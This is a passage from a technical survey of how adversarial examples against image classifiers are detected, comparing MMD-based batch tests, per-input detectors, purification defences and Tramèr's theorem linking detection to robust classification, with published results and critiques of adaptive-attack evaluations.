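where $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on these features, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and $\epsilon_0$ is a number between 0 and 1. An attack that barely changes the pixels must still change the classifier's features a lot in order to change its answer, so the features give the test much more to work with.

Earlier studies had also neglected the kernel's settings. SAMMD chooses $\epsilon_0$ and the two bandwidths to maximise

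$$J=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)}{\sigma_{H_1}(P,Q)} .$$

The denominator measures how much the estimated MMD varies from sample to sample when the distributions differ. For large samples, the test's power depends mainly on this ratio. SAMMD tunes the kernel on one part of the data and runs the test on the rest, because tuning and testing on the same inputs would exaggerate chance differences.

The remaining problem is that attacked inputs may not be independent, for example when an attacker makes several versions of one photograph. Gao and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 test image four times and found that a standard measure of dependence between random subsets rose by up to 14%. An ordinary MMD test then raised too many alarms even when both sets came from the same collection. SAMMD replaces the shuffling with a method called the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the estimate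 by random weights

$$w_{i+1}=a\,w_i+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;\xi_i ,\qquad 0<a<1 .$$

Each $\xi_i$ is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Neighbouring inputs get similar weights, more so as $a$ approaches 1, and this preserves the dependence between the inputs. In the experiments, this weighting brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%. It would help a defender mostly on harmless data, such as successive frames from one camera, because extra alarms on attacked images do no damage.

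SAMMD had the highest power of the valid tests in the comparison against six attacks, with sets of 500 images. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack. But the limits on pixel changes ranged from 6/255 to 20/255, far above the average change of 0.8 steps in Carlini and Wagner's attack. Later measurements suggest that SAMMD is weaker against smaller changes. With batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images and a limit of 1/255, it detected only 15% to 19% of attacked batches. The repairs made MMD sensitive to attacks of the usual size, but these results don't show that it detects the smallest ones.

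### Cleaning a suspicious batch

A system that rejects every suspicious batch also throws away the clean inputs in it. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, therefore combine detection with denoising. They tune an MMD kernel in advance on clean and attacked images, then use it to train a denoising network. The training adds random noise to attacked images and minimises

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(\text{clean},\,\text{denoised}\big)+0.01\,L ,$$

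where $L$ is the classifier's loss on the denoised images. In use, batches that pass the MMD test go straight to the classifier, and the others go through the denoiser first. Clean images in unsuspicious batches thus avoid the loss of detail that denoising causes. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier defences on both clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including under white-box attacks that take the defence into account.

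A theorem in the paper connects detection with the harm an attack can do. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_B\,|P(B)-Q(B)| .$$

For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error rate on attacked data is at most the error rate on clean data plus twice this distance. They assume that attacks are norm-bounded and preserve the class. The factor of two isn't necessary. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Its error rates are $Q(E)$ and $P(E)$, which by definition differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. This argument assumes only that each input has the same correct label in both distributions. It doesn't limit the size of the changes, so it also covers semantic attacks.

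The paper infers that an attacker who avoids detection must also cause fewer errors. That would follow if the detector could measure total variation distance, but an MMD test detects only some of the differences that this distance includes. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked misclassified 8.5% of clean images. If their attack fooled it on every image, the total variation distance between the clean and adversarial distributions was at least 0.915, yet the MMD test did not detect the attack in 10,000 images.

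### Two measures of spread

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that MMD compares the wrong property for small batches. A kernel in effect places each input in a high-dimensional space, and MMD is the distance between the average positions of the two sets. Attacked images often differ from clean ones more in spread than in average position. With enough data, MMD would also detect a difference in spread, since it is a difference in distribution, but a test that measures spread directly can need far fewer inputs.

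USAD's variance discrepancy compares how widely the classifier's features scatter in each set. For a kernel $\ell$ on the features $f(x)$, the spread of the clean data is

$$V_P=\mathbb E[\ell(f(x),f(x))]-\mathbb E[\ell(f(x),f(x'))] ,$$

and the discrepancy is $(V_P-V_Q)^2$. With a Gaussian kernel the first term is always 1, so the spread is simply 1 minus the average similarity between two inputs.

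USAD's covariance discrepancy measures how unstable the features are around each image. USAD makes 200 copies of an image with faint random noise (a standard deviation of one step on the 256-step scale), passes them through the classifier and records the covariance matrix of their features. It then applies MMD to these matrices instead of the images. USAD combines its two discrepancies, accounting for how much each varies on clean data and how strongly they are correlated. A permutation test sets the threshold.

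The table shows test power on CIFAR-10 for batches of 10, 20 and 50 attacked images, where each pixel value changes by at most 4/255 and the false-alarm rate is 5%. MMD-DUAL combines several kernels. In the adaptive attack, PGD raises the classifier's loss while lowering the defender's test statistic.

| Test | PGD, 10 | PGD, 20 | PGD, 50 | Adaptive, 10 | Adaptive, 20 | Adaptive, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
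| SAMMD | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.83 | – | – | – |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Covariance discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Variance discrepancy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| USAD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ten images were thus enough for near-certain detection, whereas on MNIST Grosse and colleagues needed 50 for the fast gradient sign method and 100 for the saliency map attack. The ten-image result applies only to ResNet-18 and to batches in which every image had fooled it. On a wider network, with 50 images and the same limit, USAD's power ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 across five attacks. Smaller changes remained hard to detect. With a limit of 1/255 and 50 images, USAD's power on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.22 to 0.81 across attacks.

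Adding a statistic to a test can reduce its power. When Zhou and colleagues added MMD to USAD, the test's power against PGD at 1/255 fell from 0.77 to 0.61. A statistic that carries little signal adds noise to the combination, so a test designed to detect every kind of difference needs larger batches.

### Diluted attacks

Real batches would usually mix attacked inputs with clean ones. At the 4/255 limit, with 50 images per batch, USAD's power was still 1.00 when 60% of the images were attacked, but 0.90 at 40% and 0.35 at 20%. At 20%, the variance discrepancy alone did better than the full test, with a power of 0.78. SAMMD's power at 20% was 0.05, the same as its intended false-alarm rate.

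Larger batches compensate only partly. The next results use attacks limited to 8/255 and a fixed comparison set of 100 clean images.

| Attacked share | USAD's power, batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The theory explains why dilution is so effective. If a fraction $r$ of the batch is attacked, the difference between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to $r$. With $N$ clean images and $n$ in the batch, reliable detection needs roughly

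$$\frac{Nn}{N+n}\,r^2\Delta^2\;\gtrsim\;\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\beta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the signal, $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ is the probability of missing the attack. Halving the attacked share therefore requires about four times as much data.

The fraction on the left also shows that the defender needs enough clean images. With $N=100$ clean images, it is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it stays below 100 however large the batch is. With 10,000 clean images, it would be about 909 for a batch of 1,000. Clean images are usually easy to collect, so when only a small share of the batch is attacked, a defender could probably achieve much higher power than the table shows.

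### Attackers who know the test

Grosse and colleagues and Carlini and Wagner had tried the MMD test only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Gao and colleagues also optimised images to fool both the classifier and SAMMD. They had to use a fixed version of SAMMD's kernel, because the test retunes it on each new batch. Only 61% of these images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and SAMMD still detected them.

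The adaptive PGD attack on USAD had more effect, but mainly on small batches. It reduced the variance discrepancy's power from 1.00 to 0.19 on batches of ten images. The covariance discrepancy lost less power, perhaps because an image that has only just crossed a class boundary tends to stay sensitive to noise.

These attacks may not have been the strongest possible. Zhou and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for only five steps in the main experiments, and the printed objective has no adjustable weight to balance fooling the classifier against evading the test. Carlini and Wagner had already warned that a badly chosen objective can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) cite work suggesting that most detectors have never faced a thorough adaptive attack, and they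 design a general adaptive attack for detectors that rely on statistical differences.

USAD did much worse against an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took 200 steps and kept the changes very small. It detected 44.8% of batches of 50 images. An attacker who submitted five such batches would still have about a 95% chance of triggering at least one alarm, assuming the batches were independent. But five clean batches would also produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time, so a defender couldn't draw a firm conclusion from a single alarm.

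### Tests built for off-manifold attacks

USAD relies on two assumptions about adversarial examples. The first is that they leave the manifold of clean data, which changes the spread of their features. The second is that they exploit small perturbations, which makes them sensitive to noise. Neither assumption necessarily holds for a generated picture or a repainted photograph.

The additional experiments don't show whether USAD would detect such images. They cover attacks that limit the largest change to a pixel, the straight-line distance from the original image, the total change or the number of altered pixels. They also cover attacks transferred from other networks and an attack on video. None of these attacks changes overall colour or texture, searches a generator's latent space or uses a diffusion model. Gao and colleagues also tested only norm-bounded attacks.

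An experiment by Zhou and colleagues on a small synthetic classifier, with two inputs and a straight decision boundary, suggests how an on-manifold attack could evade detection. Increasing the spread of the points raised the variance discrepancy from 0.004 to 0.218 but left the covariance discrepancy at zero. Moving the points closer to the boundary raised the covariance discrepancy instead. By the same logic, a batch of realistic images would pass both checks if their features were spread as widely as those of clean images and the classifier was confidently wrong about them. An attacker who can choose among many generated images could select for both properties.

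A two-sample test might still flag a large batch of generated images, though not necessarily because they are adversarial. Encoding and decoding a photograph can by itself change a classifier's answer, and people notice most of the edits that current attacks make. The test could detect the same changes, but then it would also flag harmless images from the same generator. An informative experiment would compare three batches: real photographs, generated images that the classifier gets right, and generated images that it gets wrong. Only a difference between the two generated batches would be evidence of an attack.

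These tests in general can raise false alarms on harmless changes. Zhou and colleagues measured this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set. The covariance discrepancy raised an alarm on 7.8% of CIFAR-10.1 batches and the variance discrepancy on 9.8%, instead of the intended 5%. They don't report the rate for the combined test. When they raised the thresholds until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches caused an alarm, each statistic still detected more than 99% of the PGD batches.

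Those thresholds depend on knowing the harmless change in advance, and CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift. A new camera, a change of season or a day with unusually many pictures of dogs would probably alter the features more. Large pixel attacks stand out clearly from a mild shift, but a subtler on-manifold attack might not. On video, USAD detected 81.5% of 65 attacked clips without any false alarms, but the frames of a clip aren't independent, so the permutation test doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms.

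Tabular data has received little attention since 2017. The DREBIN and MicroRNA experiments remain the main evidence, and neither required the altered records to be plausible. USAD can't be applied directly to tabular data because it needs the internal features of a neural network, and the faint random noise it adds makes no sense for a category such as "rents" or "owns".

### A batch of genuine mistakes

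A short calculation, given here only as an illustration, shows that a batch can be detectable even if every input in it is genuine. Let $E$ again be the region where the classifier is wrong, and let $m=P(E)$ be the probability that a clean input falls there. The attacker alters nothing. They collect genuine inputs from $E$, in the proportions in which these occur naturally, and submit them so that they make up a fraction $r$ of the batch. The remaining inputs are an ordinary clean sample. The distribution of the batch is then

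$$Q=(1-r)\,P+r\,P(\,\cdot\mid E),$$

and its difference from the clean distribution is $Q-P=r\,[P(\,\cdot\mid E)-P]$. The set on which this difference is largest is $E$ itself, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=r(1-m).$$

If the classifier gets 5% of clean inputs wrong and the attacker supplies 20% of the batch, the distance is $0.2\times0.95=0.19$, and errors rise from 5% to 24% of the batch. The distance is always at least as large as the rise in the error rate, so no attack that leaves labels unchanged can produce this many errors with a smaller distance. A batch can therefore be unlikely under the clean distribution even when each input in it is plausible on its own.

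This also applies to generated on-manifold examples. If they keep their true class and the classifier gets them all wrong, a batch of only these examples is at a distance of at least $1-m$ from clean data. A more accurate classifier has a smaller $m$, so the same attack has to move the batch farther from clean data.

The distance limits the power of any test on a single input to at most 0.19 above its false-alarm rate, so a test with 5% false alarms detects at most 24% of attacked inputs. A batch provides more evidence. If someone labels 50 inputs by hand and raises an alarm when the classifier got at least six wrong, the alarm is raised for about 4% of clean batches and 99% of attacked ones.

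An automatic test has no such labels. If it knew which inputs lay in $E$, the developer could simply correct the classifier. MMD has to rely on misclassified inputs looking different from others under its kernel, and dilution weakens that signal as well:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=r^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P,\,P(\,\cdot\mid E)\big).$$

At $r=0.2$, only 4% of the original squared discrepancy remains. The photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues selected for their difficulty differed clearly, as a set, from ImageNet's test images, which gives some reason to expect a usable signal. Some of that difference may come from the websites that supplied the photographs rather than from their difficulty. A trained detector caught most of CONSERVAttack's events, which also suggests a usable signal.

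A batch test offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one success, such as a single fraudulent loan. If one input in a batch of 1,000 comes from the attacker and the classifier normally makes 50 mistakes per batch, the expected number of mistakes rises to about 51. The actual number typically varies by about seven between clean batches, so even someone who knew every true label would see nothing unusual in the count.

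## Detectors that judge one input at a time

A detector that examines each input separately could catch a single altered photograph or fraudulent loan application, which a batch test would probably miss. It scores each input, and if the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the input instead of acting on the classifier's answer.

Most of these detectors assume that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold. An attacked image should then be improbable under a model of the data, far from clean images, or hard for a generative model to reconstruct. An on-manifold adversarial example may show none of these signs.

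A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of clean inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, only about one in 54 rejected inputs is an attack. The detection rate also depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh et al., 2021) distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the detector, those who know only what kind it is, and those who know its design and training data.

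### PixelDefend and local intrinsic dimensionality

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured density with a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The detector compares this probability with those of the training images and treats an image that ranks near the bottom as suspicious. On CIFAR-10, attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 lowered the probability noticeably. Random noise also lowered it, although it reduced the classifier's accuracy much less. The score therefore responds to noise in general, which a realistic generated image may not contain.

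PixelDefend also tries to repair images, a defence called purification. It looks for the most probable image within a small distance of the input and passes that to the classifier. Its developers considered a direct attack on the whole system impractical, because the attacker would have to compute gradients through a very long calculation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, avoided the problem. The repaired image $g(x)$ is always close to $x$, so they ran the repair normally but ignored it when calculating the gradient:

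$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

With changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the 46% claimed for the same kind of classifier.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is a distance score. It estimates how many dimensions the data have around a point from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LID}=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}.$$

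In a space with many dimensions, most neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. An image pushed off a thin manifold should therefore get a higher estimate than a clean one. Athalye and colleagues found that LID missed adversarial examples that the classifier assigned to the wrong class with high confidence, even though the attack ignored the detector. Such an image may lie so far inside the wrong class's region that its neighbours look normal. Both methods failed against small pixel changes, the kind of attack that best fits their premise.

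### Traces left by a diffusion model

In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) use a diffusion model to bring out traces of an attack. They run the model backwards to turn an image into noise, then forwards to rebuild the image. They then train a network to tell rebuilt attacked images from rebuilt clean ones, rather than measuring the reconstruction error.

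On equal numbers of attacked and clean ImageNet pictures, the detector's accuracy was 93.2% for PGD with changes of up to 1/255 and 99.8% with changes of up to 8/255. Its lowest accuracy was 88.9%, on Carlini and Wagner's attack. The transformation is slow because it needs many rebuilding steps. Cutting them from 1,000 to 250 reduced accuracy on the weakest PGD attack to 53%, barely better than guessing.

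The set included one attack meant to stay close to the manifold, DiffAttack. The detector caught all of its images and accepted 99.8% of the clean ones. It may have detected something other than the attack, so this result is not clear evidence against the idea that such attacks evade detection. The method comes from a detector of diffusion-generated images, so it may have recognised that a diffusion model produced the pictures, whether or not they fooled a classifier. The study didn't test photographs that had passed through DiffAttack's generator without an attack. DiffAttack also shrank the pictures, and Lorenz and colleagues filled the missing edges with zeros. They don't say whether they did the same to the clean pictures. If they didn't, the border alone would be enough to identify the attacked ones.

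The detector caught very few attacks of kinds it had not seen in training. It seems to have learned the traces of particular attacks, since a detector that recognised departures from the manifold in general should have caught many of the unseen kinds too. A related version could also often identify which attack had produced an image. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited against unseen and adaptive attacks, and they recommend it only as an addition to other defences.

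### Distances between embeddings

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) compares an image's embedding in a vision-language model such as CLIP with those of clean images. It uses four scores: the average distance to the ten nearest embeddings in a random clean batch, LID, the Mahalanobis distance, and an estimate of density.

A theorem in the paper is meant to explain why these scores work. Let $z$ be a clean embedding within $\alpha$ of the manifold, $z'$ an attacked one more than $3\alpha$ away, and $u$ a random clean embedding. The theorem states that

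$$\mathbb E\,\|z'-u\|>\mathbb E\,\|z-u\| .$$

Being far from the manifold doesn't guarantee this. If the clean embeddings were spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, an attacked embedding at the centre would be far from the manifold. But it would be 1 away from every clean embedding, while two random clean embeddings would be about 1.27 apart on average. The argument therefore also needs conditions on the shape of the manifold or the direction of the attack.

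The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, and some also changed one word or word fragment in the text. None used semantic edits or generated images. When CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder classified images, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of at least 0.996 on all five datasets. It was much less reliable for ALBEF and TCL, which also merge the image and text into a joint embedding. The next table gives detection AUCs for the task of matching Flickr30k photographs with captions. The adaptive attack also lowers the detector's score.

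| Model and target of the image attack | Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours, adaptive | LID | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50), image embedding | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (vision transformer), image embedding | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ALBEF, joint embedding | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| TCL, joint embedding | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

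The 0.33 for TCL means that attacked images were usually closer to their clean neighbours than clean images were, the opposite of what the theorem predicts. The paper concludes that GeoDetect remains robust to adaptive attacks. That fits LID on COCO, a second set of captioned photographs, where its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.95, but the nearest-neighbour score fell almost to chance on several models.

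### A detector with a proof

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar et al., October 2026) compares an image's neighbours in two spaces. The first is the classifier's embedding space. The detector creates the second by multiplying each pixel value by a power of ten and rounding the result to the prime just below or above it, depending on a secret bit. For example, a value of 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41.

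When an attack makes a classifier label a picture of a dog as a cat, the picture's neighbours in embedding space become mostly cats. A small change hardly moves the picture in the rounded space, so its neighbours there stay about the same. The detector measures the mismatch between the two sets of neighbours with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one set of points with those within another. It also compares the neighbours' class labels and passes six measurements to a small trained classifier.

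The theorem gives a lower bound $\tau$ on the difference between the mismatch for attacked images and the mismatch for clean ones:

$$\tau=\Omega(d\,\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)-O(R^2).$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, $\varepsilon$ the largest change to any of them, $\sigma$ a measure of how strongly the embedding responds to a change in the input, and $R$ the size of a clean neighbourhood in the rounded space. If the second term is larger than the first, the guarantee is empty. The proof relies on a local approximation of the embedding's response, which suits faint noise better than a new pose or a repainted background. Kaul and colleagues describe the guarantees as local, not as results about the whole manifold.

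The table shows detection accuracy on CIFAR-10; random guessing would score 50%. Feature squeezing checks whether simplifying an image changes the classifier's prediction, and MagNet uses an autoencoder's reconstruction of the image.

| Attack | Prime rounding | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.8 | 91.3 | 74.4 | 81.0 |
| Fast gradient sign | 98.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 | 44.7 |
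| Pixel flip | 97.0 | 51.7 | 51.4 | 49.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 48.6 |
| "Semantic rotation" | 95.9 | 50.3 | 52.7 | 49.1 |

The last row is a semantic attack that the paper attributes to Hosseini and Poovendran, who shifted an image's hue and saturation. The older detectors did no better than chance on it, as one would expect if they mainly detect noise. But MagNet also failed on the fast gradient sign method, which does add noise, so its failure on the colour attack is weak evidence about on-manifold examples. The new detector's success is also hard to interpret, because a strong hue shift often produces colours that real photographs don't contain. AdvAD, another attack in the study, uses the steps of a diffusion process but aims for imperceptible changes and doesn't search a generator's outputs.

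Detection fell to between 84% and 90% against adaptive attackers who knew everything except the secret bits, so the theorem's conditions can't hold for every small change. The secret may also offer little protection, because an attacker could probably approximate the detector well without it. When pixel values are scaled to 10,000, as in one of the paper's examples, rounding to a neighbouring prime moves a pixel by less than one step on the 256-step scale.

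*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) instead trains a detector on semantic edits, including changes of texture or material and geometric changes such as rotation, along with pixel noise and patches. The detector reached 90.7% accuracy and an AUC of 0.92 on small ImageNet pictures. This shows that a detector can learn to recognise known kinds of edits, but not that those edits leave the manifold. A detector that associates rotation with attacks might also reject harmless photographs taken at an angle.

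### What purification can remove

Purification replaces an input with a nearby output of a generative model before classifying it. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the code whose generated image is closest to the input:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 .$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$. If the attacker chose an input that the generator can produce exactly, so that $x=G(z_0)$, the smallest possible distance is zero. A perfect search returns the same image, and the classifier makes the same mistake. A detector that measures reconstruction error also misses this image, because the error is zero.

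Athalye and colleagues confirmed on MNIST that Defense-GAN's generator can produce adversarial examples. In principle, these reduce the defence's accuracy to 0% if its search always finds the attacker's image. The defence still classified 55% of digits correctly because the search often failed to find that image and returned a different one. A better search could therefore weaken the defence.

Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure have some chance against on-manifold attacks because they add random noise to an image and then remove it. They return one of many plausible images that could have led to the same noisy version, so they slightly change even an image exactly on the manifold. If errors are rare, as on the concentric spheres, the classifier gets most of these nearby images right, and the random change may undo the attack. To counter this, an attacker can choose an image whose neighbours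 are mostly misclassified too. The defender can add more noise, but that makes the purifier more likely to change the image's class, for example by turning a "5" into a "6".

DiffPure's published results don't establish how well this works. Lorenz and colleagues list 67.8% accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images and 40.9% under PGD, but PGD adds the kind of noise that purification is designed to remove. A better test would use generated images that people label correctly but the classifier gets wrong, and would also measure how often purification changes the class that people assign to an image.

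### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a good detector can be used to build a good classifier. A detector $f_{\det}$ either returns a class or rejects the input. It is robust on an image $x$ with label $y$, up to distance $\varepsilon$, if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects each altered version within $\varepsilon$ or labels it $y$. A detector that rejects everything is not robust, because a robust detector must accept the clean image.

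The new classifier never rejects. Given an altered image $\hat x$, it works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$ and, if the detector returns a class, gives that class as its answer.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches for any image $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for $x'$.

Suppose the attacker has moved the image by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search always succeeds, because the clean image $x$ is within reach and the detector accepts it. Whichever image the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

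$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac\varepsilon2+\frac\varepsilon2=\varepsilon .$$

A robust detector either rejects each image within this distance or labels it $y$. The detector accepted $x'$, so the label of $x'$ must be $y$. The new classifier is therefore robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ on every image for which the detector is robust up to $\varepsilon$. It is in effect a purifier that uses the detector instead of a generative model to decide which images are acceptable.

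The reverse also holds for ordinary pixel distances. A classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be used to build a detector that rejects an input if any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. If an attacker moves an image by $\varepsilon$, the midpoint between the original and the altered image is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the detector rejects the altered image if the classifier mislabels it.

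These constructions don't provide a usable classifier, because searching the whole neighbourhood of an image for one that a neural network accepts is generally intractable. The theorem also doesn't rule out a fast detector for a problem on which every robust classifier is slow. But the constructions need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones.

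The theorem thus provides a check on published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have at least 75% robust accuracy against changes with a straight-line length of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, which probably explains why the reported results were so high. Certified defences, whose figures are proven, fit the theory much better. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that distance.

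### Measuring distance along the manifold

The step from detector to classifier relies only on the triangle inequality, so it still works if distance means the length of the shortest path along the manifold. A detector that handles on-manifold changes up to $\varepsilon$ can then be turned into a slow classifier that handles them up to $\varepsilon/2$. The search must also stay on the manifold, so building this classifier requires an exact description of the manifold and a great deal of computing time.

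Distance between images in a generator's latent space can violate the triangle inequality, because several codes can produce the same image. Suppose the distance between two images is the smallest distance between their codes. If image B has two codes that are far apart, image A can have a code near one of them and image C a code near the other. A and C are then both close to B but can be far from each other, so the proof, which relies on the inequality, fails. Redefining distance as the length of the shortest chain of such steps between images restores the inequality, but it treats A and C as close.

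The step from classifier to detector also requires a midpoint between two inputs. A path along a connected manifold has one, but the midpoint of a straight line between two points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, off the manifold. Tabular data may have no midpoints, since nothing lies halfway between "rents" and "owns". Tramèr states the reverse theorem for any metric, but the proof requires midpoints to exist.

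The argument also fails if $\varepsilon$ is large enough to turn a "5" into a "6" along the manifold. No detector can then be robust on both digits, because it would have to label the clean "6" correctly and also reject it or label it a "5". One could count only paths that stay within a class, but the search would then require the true class, which the classifier is supposed to determine. The argument therefore applies to small semantic changes and has little bearing on attacks whose only limit is that people still recognise the object.

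Even where the theorem applies, it is less useful as a check on detectors of on-manifold attacks, because there is no long-established record of robust accuracy against these attacks to compare with. Results for robustness in pixel distance can't replace that record. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) constructs a problem that a small classifier can solve robustly if its developer knows the distance measure during training, but that no small classifier can solve robustly if the attacker's measure is chosen after training.

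Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, allow arbitrary inputs, so they need no distance measure, and they also limit computing power. They prove that every classification task that is learnable within certain limits has at least one of the following: an attack that fools every defender whose computing resources are below roughly the square root of the attacker's, or a defence that withstands every attacker with a similar disadvantage. The defence works either by answering mostly correctly or by flagging the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. The theorem covers semantic and generated images, but it doesn't establish which alternative holds for photographs.

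### Raising the attacker's cost

Grosse and colleagues argued in 2017 that a detector can be worthwhile without being perfect. They gave a classifier an extra output for adversarial inputs. The classifier either detected more than 80% of these inputs or forced the attacker to make changes more than 2.5 times as large.

A detector deters attackers more when failed attempts have consequences. If it catches each attempt with 90% probability, independently of the others, an attacker needs ten attempts on average to get one through. Needing ten attempts is a strong deterrent if a bank closes the account after the first rejection, but a weak one if the attacker can open new accounts for free. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test inputs privately and submit only one that passes.

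Rejecting inputs also has a downside for the defender. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that studies usually assign no loss to rejecting an altered input, which favours systems that reject slightly altered images they could have classified correctly. They instead assign a higher loss to rejecting small changes than to rejecting large ones. By this measure, their own method reduced the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, including under adaptive attacks.

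For on-manifold attacks, the size of the change is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. To avoid a detector of pixel noise, an attacker may have to repaint a scene or generate a new image, which changes far more pixels. This adds little work if the result only has to stay recognisable, as with an illegal sports stream, and more if it also has to get past a human moderator.
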